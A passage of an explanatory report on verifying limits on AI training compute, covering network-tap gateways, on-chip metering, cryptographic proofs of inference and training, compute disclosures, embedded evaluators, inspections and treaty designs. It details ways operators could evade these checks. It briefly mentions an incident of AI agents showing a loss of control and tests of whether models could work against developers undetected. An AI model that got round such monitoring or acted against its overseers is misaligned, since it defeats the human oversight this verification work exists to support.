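One solution is to make the order fixed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. Fixing the order is harder for large models, because developers often split individual layers between the chips of a server. Forcing those chips to combine their results in a fixed order currently reduces the bandwidth between them by 64 to 89%. The researchers propose new software to avoid this loss but have not built it.

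The verifier's machine must also reproduce the operator's order of additions, which depends on how the operator divided the work among its chips. A smaller cluster would have to imitate that division to get the same results. For inference, Cankaya and colleagues point out that many fast systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. The operator would have to log all of these, along with which requests the chips processed together.

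The other solution is to accept small differences. A training check can keep them small by repeating only short segments. Each repeat starts from the operator's own snapshot, so errors have little time to build up. But any tolerance gives a dishonest operator some freedom to cheat. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a service with 200,000 chips could, in the worst case, use the tolerated differences in its answers to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

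In reinforcement learning, a model's attempt at a task may depend on a web search or another outside program, and the same search may give different results a month later. The operator can record the original results so that the trusted machine can use them to repeat the training step, but repeating the step doesn't show that the recorded results were real.

### Where to repeat the work

Repeating a step requires the operator's weights, data and code, which are very valuable to a rival. The operator won't send them to the verifier's computers, and the verifier can't rely on a result from the operator's own. In their 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues propose using a data centre that both sides have verified.

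Such a facility would be far smaller than the data centres it checks, so inspecting every machine in it is more realistic. It must have no uncontrolled connection to the outside, and ideally only the verdict on each sample would leave. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes separating the powerful machines that repeat the work from a few simple devices that compute fingerprints, compare results and control what information leaves. Only the simple devices would have to be secure, which helps because nobody can fully inspect a modern AI chip.

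### Work missing from the records

A verifier can only sample what is in the log. If an operator trains a second model on the same chips at night and doesn't log it, every sample will still match.

Network taps address this gap by recording what passes through a data centre's cables. They give the verifier evidence that the operator didn't write, and the verifier can require the operator to explain all of it. Harack and colleagues call the resulting boundary around a cluster a "digital perimeter". In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues presented a secure gateway, which is a detailed design for the devices on that boundary.

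The gateway sits on every link between the chips and the outside world. When a piece of data passes through, the gateway does three things:

- It overwrites the parts of the data's address label that the sender can choose freely, since those could carry a hidden message. The replacements are random numbers to which both sides contribute, so neither side can control them.
- It holds the data briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing doesn't carry a message either.
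- It computes a fingerprint of the contents and sends only the fingerprint to the verifier.

The operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data and show which declared job it came from. For example, 3,200 of these checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

Optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that divide a beam of light, give the operator and the verifier each a copy of the signal. The operator can confirm that only fingerprints reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. The two sides therefore don't have to agree on a chip that both trust, which is a major advantage between rival states because nobody can yet rule out every hidden flaw in a complex chip.

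The gateway controls only what leaves through the cables, so an operator could still train a secret model and use it inside the same data centre, or someone could carry the weights out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards and inspectors prevent this and that the building has no other connection, but they acknowledge that ensuring this is a separate hard problem. They also place no limit on what an operator can secretly send in.

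Nobody has built the full device. A software simulation of part of it ran at about 39 megabits per second, while one typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Researchers have built other devices that clean up network traffic at that higher speed, so closing the gap may be mostly an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

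Taps inside the data centre could detect the training itself. The Peigné-Lefebvre proposal would fingerprint the results that servers exchange during training and compare them with the log. Its taps can't monitor traffic between chips within the same server, so a run small enough to fit on one server would go undetected. The taps would still detect a frontier run, because it needs thousands of servers.

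### Logs and signatures from the chip

A verifier could use records generated on the chips instead of monitoring the cables. A chip that counts its own operations could show directly whether an operator had exceeded a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative.

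On-chip metering gets the third rating, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Each block has an allowance of computation that runs down with use, and together the blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors every instruction and all the data going to and from the AI chip. This second design is easier to protect, but a single successful attack defeats it, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip down.

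The H100 chip already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest defence against cheating, because they are open to tampering, as are the chip's power readings. The counters could suit a regulator dealing with cooperative companies.

A chip that supports attestation holds a secret key installed at the factory. When it starts up, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs a statement containing that fingerprint. A verifier who knows the fingerprint of an approved program can then confirm that the chip started that program. The signature doesn't show how long the program ran or how much it computed, unless the program keeps its own log.

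Attestation works only for someone who trusts the chipmaker. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the manufacturer's keys and control software. Song also objects that it ties the check to particular Nvidia-style chips, which leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. An American regulator might accept Nvidia's signature, but the Chinese government would have little reason to, nor would the US government have much reason to trust a signature from Huawei.

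| Method | What it records | Whose hardware the verifier must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | Operations, memory use, traffic | The chipmaker's, running software the operator can reach | On current chips, but weak against cheating |
| New on-chip meter | Operations counted against an allowance | The maker of the meter | Requires R&D |
| Attestation | The software a chip has started | The chipmaker's | On some current chips |
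| Secure gateway | Fingerprints of traffic in and out | Its own, with the operator checking the output | Design without a full prototype |

New hardware would also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop metering, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips built for verification to take six to ten years. Taps are more promising in the near term because engineers can add them to existing data centres.

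### Proving an answer without repeating it

A cryptographic proof could remove the need for a trusted place to repeat the work. The operator produces a file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer, and a false claim has almost no chance of passing. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the person checking it learns nothing about the weights.

It may seem impossible to check a calculation without redoing it, but there is a simple example. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The checker picks a random list of numbers, r, and tests whether:

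A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, while the test takes about 100 million. Proof systems for language models apply more elaborate tests of this kind to every step of the calculation and keep the tables hidden.

Producing such a proof takes far more work than the original calculation. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, proving inference used to be many orders of magnitude slower than running it, but several groups have been narrowing the gap over the past two years.

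FlashProve, which Anthropic announced on 3 November 2026, shows how far they have come. It proves that a particular model produced a particular reply, and Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The following figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
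| Preparation, once per model | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check the proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Extra computing compared with normal service | About 72-fold overall, 94-fold at the heaviest load |

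A proof is about 4,600 times as large as the text it covers, but still easy to download and check. A 72- to 94-fold overhead would be far too high if every request had to be proved, but it is more manageable for an audit. If an operator commits to all its requests and has to prove a randomly chosen one in a thousand, the average overhead falls to between 7 and 9%.

Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Most chatbots pick their tokens at random, and FlashProve doesn't check whether the service did so in the way it promised. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, which is developing Sable as a rival system, so he has an interest in pointing out these limits, but they are specific enough for others to confirm.

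FlashProve also proves a slightly different model from the one a company would normally serve. Proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic, so Anthropic converted the model to integers. Solberg reports that the converted model's top-ranked token differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A company would have to serve the integer version or accept that some honest replies have no valid proof.

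Sable has the same difficulty, but it covers a whole reply, including the random choice of tokens. Proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same text with Sable's integer version of the model. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters. However, Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

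Song tries to avoid the integer version by testing random parts of the computation the company actually ran. At the default settings, a company could get just under half of that computation wrong and still pass. That tolerance is reasonable for catching a company that swaps in a cheaper model, since nearly all of the computation would then be wrong, but it is much too loose for a treaty.

### Proofs of training

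FlashProve proves that certain weights produced a reply during inference. It does not prove anything about how those weights were trained, so they could have come from a permitted run or an illegal one. An operator also cannot use these proofs to account for all its chips' time. A proof shows that someone did the calculation, but not when or on which chips, so the operator's chips could have spent the rest of the day training.

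Proving a training run is much harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to the run's length, each step's dependence on the previous one, the use of randomness, and computation that is orders of magnitude more complex. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 975,000 steps would take nearly 28 years, for a network thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

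VeriLoRA, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, has worked on models of up to 13 billion parameters, taking about 250 seconds per step. It applies only to a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

In zkLLMPoT, a system by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some test data, and the developer proves what score the model gets on it. This could help a regulator confirm a developer's claims about a secret model's abilities. Although the name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, the system doesn't prove the training steps or give any information about how much computation the training took.

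The most practical system so far, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), combines sampling with cryptography. It logs a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step and repeats a random 1% of the steps during the run. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It caught nearly every attempt to add enough undeclared data to affect a model's behaviour.

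Repeating 1% of steps gives a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one who falsifies a single step. The larger weakness for a treaty is that the checking happens on the trainer's own machines. The working version relies on a program whose code Liu and Sharma have scrambled, and it assumes that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour. That may be good enough for their purpose of letting researchers trust each other's published results, but a government's intelligence service would probably find a way to reverse-engineer the program.

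Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a stronger check for much larger models. The operator would log fingerprints of six intermediate results in every layer at every step, while taps recorded the traffic between servers. If the auditor challenged a step, the operator would repeat it on its own chips and then prove, in zero knowledge, that randomly chosen parts of the calculation agree with both sets of fingerprints. The proof would cover the rounded arithmetic the chips used, so the operator would not need an integer version of the model.

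They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the cost of producing the proofs. Most of the increase comes from making the calculations repeatable. Baker and colleagues earlier estimated a 500,000-fold overhead for older methods that prove the whole run. Most of the difference comes from proving only samples.

The new estimate deserves caution, because the authors have not built the system and list 13 unsolved problems. They think a usable proof of concept would take about three years. Ansari also counts proof of training among the least mature mechanisms that a treaty would need. Until someone builds such a system, repeating samples of the work in a jointly verified data centre is the more realistic way to check a large run.

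Even if the project succeeds on schedule, its first version would cover only the pre-training of dense models in one data centre. Later extensions would have to cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several sites, all of which frontier developers already use.

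## Compute audits, inspections and insiders

Proofs of training may be years away, but a developer's records already show what its chips have been doing, and its employees know much of this too. Auditors, inspectors and interviewers can use both sources without much new technology. What they learn depends mainly on how much access they get.

### Publishing where the compute goes

A developer's software assigns jobs to its chips, so the developer can find out what each chip did. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regular public disclosures based on this information.

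The company would log each job's GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour), the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also point to the code and data, and to any AI agent that started it. For a customer's request, it would record whether the text was later used in training. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-hours, sort the jobs into categories and publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the result.

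Dean and Larsen give one example of an ordinary disclosure and another for a company that has deliberately moved compute away from making its models more capable:

| Category | Ordinary example | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
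| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Safeguard classifiers are models that check customers' requests for misuse. Idle compute includes spare chips, broken hardware and new racks not yet in use. Capabilities R&D covers training more capable models, experimenting with better algorithms, preparing data, and using models internally for any of these purposes. In the first example, the company's total for capabilities is 66% because it includes the 2% of customer service that feeds into training. A company that trains on its answers to paying customers is also producing training data when it serves them.

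The percentages are illustrative, but they are plausible compared with Epoch AI's estimate of roughly half for OpenAI's R&D in 2025 and the two-thirds in Anthropic's accounts.

Covering all research has a clear advantage over covering only final training runs, because Epoch AI found that final runs were a small share of R&D spending at all three companies it studied. But readers can learn little about any particular run from the published shares. If final runs took 10% of the R&D compute in the first example, they would account for about 7% of the company's total. The company could double that share by cutting back on experiments without changing the published figures, so only an auditor with access to the underlying log would notice.

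### Sorting research into two kinds

The hardest part is separating capabilities research from other research. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition and many edge cases. For example, training a model to admit when it is unsure makes it both safer and a better product. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is about to help OpenAI monitor training runs, fix unwanted behaviour and improve alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). Better debugging could easily help OpenAI train stronger models too.

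Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This is a sensible rule for a compute limit because it leaves less room to exempt borderline projects, but some useful safety research would have to compete with ordinary model development for the same limited compute.

AI systems and human reviewers would do the sorting together. The company would also describe about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used, so that outsiders could judge the result. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project, but readers would still have to recognise the mistake from the company's own description.

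### What an error of 6% leaves open

A company has limited reason to falsify a disclosure that only informs the public. A limit on capabilities research would give it a stronger reason, because every job it can label as something else frees up compute for the work it most wants to do. Dean and Larsen therefore think the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even when companies have this incentive to mislabel jobs.

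The total number of chip-hours is easier to audit than its division among the categories, which takes more judgement. Colossus 2 has about 440,000 chips, so a log covering two weeks should add up to about 148 million chip-hours. If it contained only 130 million, the company would have to explain the other 18 million. The 6% is an estimate for a system that nobody has tried yet, and Larsen and Dean write in the blog post announcing the proposal that they are not very confident in any of its details.

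Suppose the 6% refers to a company's total compute. At the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would be about 35 million H100-hours every two weeks. At 30% utilisation, this is enough for:

35 × 10^6 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.30 ≈ 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B took about the same amount. An audit that accurate could therefore miss a run of that size every two weeks.

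It could still be good enough to verify a slowdown. Larsen and Dean suggest limiting capabilities work to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. An error of six percentage points would let a company reach 21% undetected. That is 40% over the limit, but less than a third of the 66% in the ordinary example.

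AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes among its earlier options a minimum share of compute for serving customers. This might be easier to check, because customers pay for the service and an auditor could compare the log with payments and usage records from outside the company. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also favour moving resources away from the riskiest research, but only once automated AI research has passed a danger threshold. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harm.

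Dean and Larsen want false figures to have legal consequences. Companies would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Later, the disclosure would move to financial reports or come under a dedicated regulation. Dean and Larsen expect the legal risk to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully before publishing them. It would not stop executives who were prepared to lie, or employees who were hiding work from management.

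Competitors that agreed on a limit could also violate competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American courts might treat such an agreement as a way to restrict output or slow innovation. A company can publish its own figures without agreeing on a limit with competitors, so disclosure could start before governments settle that question.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

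An auditor needs access to the company's systems, and in September 2026 two developers promised something close to it. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Holland & Knight describes the access he proposed as ongoing and similar to an employee's, covering internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

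Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators were to have employee-like access, according to NPR. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic that involves promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies. Neither firm addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Among other voluntary steps, they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could keep that commitment without letting anyone count its training runs. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told NPR that companies can almost dictate their terms to evaluators, and that only a legal requirement would change this. Illinois will require annual audits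 from 2028.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for outside testers to work inside AI companies earlier in a model's development. Testers have usually received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do serious damage while only its developer is using it.

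### What OpenAI has let them see

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is offering them resources that include intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord.

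The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. All four assessors will see something of training, though in different ways:

| Assessor | Task | Access related to training | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, which measures AI systems' abilities and risks | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Intermediate versions of the model, its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | One run only |
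| Apollo Research | Test whether models could work against their developers undetected | Selected intermediate versions, training data, and records of changes made during training | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs | It may not publish results about internal-only models |
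| Goodfire | Analyse models from the inside and help fix problems | Monitoring of training runs | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is far more than the public can see, and METR's assessment may reveal a lot about one very large run. But OpenAI and METR have agreed on the run to assess, and none of the four tasks involves listing all of OpenAI's training runs or matching their compute to its chips. The assessors could learn how a model behaved during training without finding out whether OpenAI was training another elsewhere.

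OpenAI's critics also doubt that it has kept Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

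Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the project's terms. The project lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve the participants. Transluce accepts no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce can publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's.

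Apollo Research will have more time. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is allowed to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers can at least tell whether it found nothing or was unable to look.

Separately from the embedded evaluators, METR has also worked with Anthropic, which gave it confidential data, including test scores of unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would help others go faster.

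Even with good access, a small team may not be able to read all the records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts how three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident over a total of six days at OpenAI. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The agents involved in the incident had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so each researcher would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day to cover them all. The team instead relied heavily on AI agents, and found that their analyses were often wrong or overconfident. An auditor checking a company's whole job log would have far more to read, although a random sample would be enough to answer many questions.

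### Counting chips and sealing racks

Even a perfect audit of the log would cover only the chips in it, but inspectors can visit the building and check what is there. Meta's cluster for Llama 3 had 1,536 racks with 16 chips each. A small team could count the racks fairly quickly, then open a random sample and compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared list. If 5% of the racks didn't match, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

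Seals help inspectors detect tampering between visits. An inspector puts a numbered, hard-to-copy seal on a rack door, an unused network socket or a power meter, photographs it, and checks it on the next visit. Nuclear inspectors use seals similarly. A broken seal on a rack shows that someone opened it but not what they did, and operators sometimes have to open racks for repairs.

Seals are especially useful for chips that are supposed to be idle. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of the compute is idle. At OpenAI's estimated size, that would be about 122,000 H100-equivalents, enough to pass the European threshold within days. If the operator disconnects these chips and inspectors seal them, the operator can't use them again unnoticed. It would have to leave some spares unsealed, though, because chips fail often and need quick replacement.

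An operator can stop a job in seconds, so an hour's warning of an inspection may be enough to hide a forbidden training run. Removing thousands of chips takes much longer and involves trucks, which satellites or cameras at the gate might record. Inspectors who arrive within a day or two therefore have a good chance of finding undeclared hardware, but they can't count on catching a run in progress.

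Countries can also disagree about the number of visits. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

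Those numbers were for a whole country, but inspectors could make that many visits to a single data centre, on random days. If the operator carried out one secret 67-day run during the year, the chance of at least one visit falling within it would be 46% with three visits and 76% with seven. For a five-day run, the chances would be only 4% and 9%. Larger data centres make runs shorter, so surprise visits are becoming less useful for catching runs in progress. Inspectors can learn about past runs only if the operator or the chips have kept trustworthy logs, which an agreement could require.

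More inspections also create more opportunities for spying. An inspector who opens racks and follows cables may learn how a developer connects its chips, and War on the Rocks argues that AI tools will let governments infer more and more from what their inspectors collect. Even operators with no violations to hide will therefore want to limit what inspectors can photograph or measure.

### What employees know

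An employee may know about a run that appears in no log. A researcher may know what the model is for and how well it is learning, while a technician may know only which racks are busy. Someone in finance may notice a large bill for rented chips that doesn't match any declared project. An interviewer can question these employees separately, compare their answers with each other and with the job log, and ask for records that could explain any mismatch.

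Large runs have usually involved many people. Meta's paper on Llama 3 credits more than 500, though many of them worked on smaller models or other parts of the project. Suppose that each person who knows about a forbidden run has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, and that they decide independently:

| People who know | Chance of at least one report in a year |
|---|---|
| 500 | 99% |
| 200 | 87% |
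| 20 | 18% |
| 5 | 5% |

In reality, people in the same organisation don't decide independently. They may all believe that the project protects their country, or fear losing their jobs, their company shares or, in some countries, their freedom. The true chance could then be much lower, even if hundreds of people know about the project. A careful operator can also divide the work so that most of the staff never learn what it is for. Technicians at a data centre, for example, may believe that the chips are serving customers.

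An insider's report is most useful as a lead, because one employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge. If the report names a building and a date, auditors know which records to request and inspectors know where to go. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence, because people who know about a secret run may stay quiet out of loyalty or fear.

### Protection for people who speak up

American law gives AI whistleblowers only partial protection. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It would not normally cover a technician who noticed an unexplained training run. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a secret training run may be legal.

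Moving compute disclosures into financial reports would also help whistleblowers. US law already protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, so an employee who knew the figures were false would have a recognised violation to report.

Congress might go further and protect AI staff who blow the whistle. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Wiblin sees some signs that such protection could win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. He is less sure of this than of support for stronger export controls.

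Apollo's terms make it difficult for OpenAI employees to take concerns to its embedded evaluators. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. These rules may protect trade secrets, but they make this a poor route for an employee who wants to report wrongdoing by the company.

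Recent dismissals may also discourage people from talking. OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. All three have since criticised the terms for embedded assessors. thezvi points out that the dismissals could make others more reluctant to help, whether or not they were justified.

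Lawsuits can also reveal what a company knows, because courts can force it to hand over documents and make its employees testify under oath. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit requires a legal claim and usually comes long after the events.

### When agents start the jobs

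Automation could reduce the number of people who know about a run. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training Anthropic's models on its own, but that development could speed up further. If AI agents do most of the work of preparing and supervising a run, a company might need five people who understand it instead of 200. At the 1% rate in the table, the chance of a report within a year would drop from 87% to 5%.

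Agents do leave written records that people might not. Dean and Larsen's log would show which agent started each research job and include transcripts of much of the company's internal use of models, so an auditor could trace a training run back to the instruction behind it. But the company controls those records, and an agent has no career or conscience that would lead it to contact a regulator unless someone designed it to.

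## Combining the tools in an agreement between rivals

No tool described so far would, on its own, satisfy a government that expected its rival to cheat. An operator can smooth its power draw, leave work out of the log or choose staff who will keep quiet. Proposals for agreements between rival states combine several tools, so that an operator that evades one check still has to evade the others.

### When weak checks add up to a strong one

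Suppose a verifier has three checks, each of which misses 30% of violations. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same violation is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Each of these checks misses 30% of violations, but together they would catch more than 97% if their failures were independent. If one weakness causes all their failures, they all miss the same violations, and the combination still misses 30%.

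Real tools probably fall somewhere in between. Say that in 10% of cases the operator has a trick that defeats all three checks. In the other cases they fail independently, each missing 22%, which keeps the overall miss rate of each check at 30%. The combination then misses:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222^3 ≈ 0.11

A fourth check with the same weakness would lower this only from 11% to about 10%. Blocking the trick would lower it to about 1%, so finding a shared weakness can help far more than adding another tool.

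Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If each of the three independent checks wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, the result depends on how many alarms the verifier needs before it acts:

| The verifier acts when | Violations missed | Innocent sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any check raises an alarm | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| At least two do | 21.6% | 0.03% |
| All three do | 65.7% | 0.0001% |

A sensible agreement might treat one alarm as a reason to ask questions and two as grounds for an inspection. The calculated chance of catching a violation is still too high, because it treats violations as random events. A government that plans to cheat will study all the checks and look for a way to evade them all at once.

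### Four ways to build an agreement

Baker and colleagues propose a design built around six "largely independent" layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own.

However, some of the layers could fail for the same reasons. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if the few people who know about a violation are loyal and lie well. Taps and sensors would both send their data to a small computing cluster that the two sides trust, so an intelligence service that compromised the cluster could defeat both layers. Undeclared chips sold years ago might have no monitoring device at all. Six layers are still much better than one, but multiplying their miss rates together would underestimate the chance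 of missing a violation.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that training spread over many sites loses little efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may also have to cover that work. They propose installing simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in data centres and repeating samples of the work in a facility that both sides have verified. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then.

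MIRI wants to halt the development of more capable AI, potentially for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

MIRI would also restrict research, because better algorithms could make a limit on computing power ineffective. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, it falls 243-fold in five years. A fifteenth of one H100 could then do what now takes 16 H100s, the most anyone could own without monitoring under the agreement. Governments would enforce the research limits mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

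Plan A would let AI development continue under a ceiling that the United States and China raise together. Under the checks described in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each side's auditors would visit the other's whitesites to confirm that the monitoring devices were working. Companies would also have to publish almost everything about how they train their models.

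Alexander reports that the team behind the plan expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges, however, that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The plan's openness may also help a cheater, since a secret project could use every method that the open projects publish.

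| Design | What it limits | What it requires | What each side must trust | Claimed cost | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Large-scale AI work, under whatever rules states agree | Six layers of devices, staff reports and intelligence | Devices that both sides have vetted, but no single layer | No total in its summary | Little for the staff-based layers; much more research for the devices |
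| Harack and colleagues | Computing in data centres | Monitoring devices and a shared data centre | Hardware that both sides have verified | "Major investments", with no total in its summary | A few years, or five in its main comparison |
| MIRI's halt | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, resident inspectors, interviews and intelligence | Mainly its own inspectors and agencies | Named but not priced in the main text | Inspections could start almost at once |
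| Plan A | How fast AI capabilities advance | Joint control of chips, audited data centres and open research | Devices and sites that both sides can audit | Single-digit billions of dollars at first, then perhaps 0.1–1% of each new data centre | One to two years for the devices |

Only Plan A has a cost estimate, which Rodriguez and Cox report from their interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants the plan to happen. But his figures would have to be far too low for cost to be the main obstacle. The estimate of a few billion dollars is about what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, and the added cost for a $20 billion data centre would be $20 million to $200 million. The greater drawback of any slowdown is that people would get some AI later or not at all. MIRI's list of drawbacks starts with these forgone benefits and also includes the loss of the American lead.

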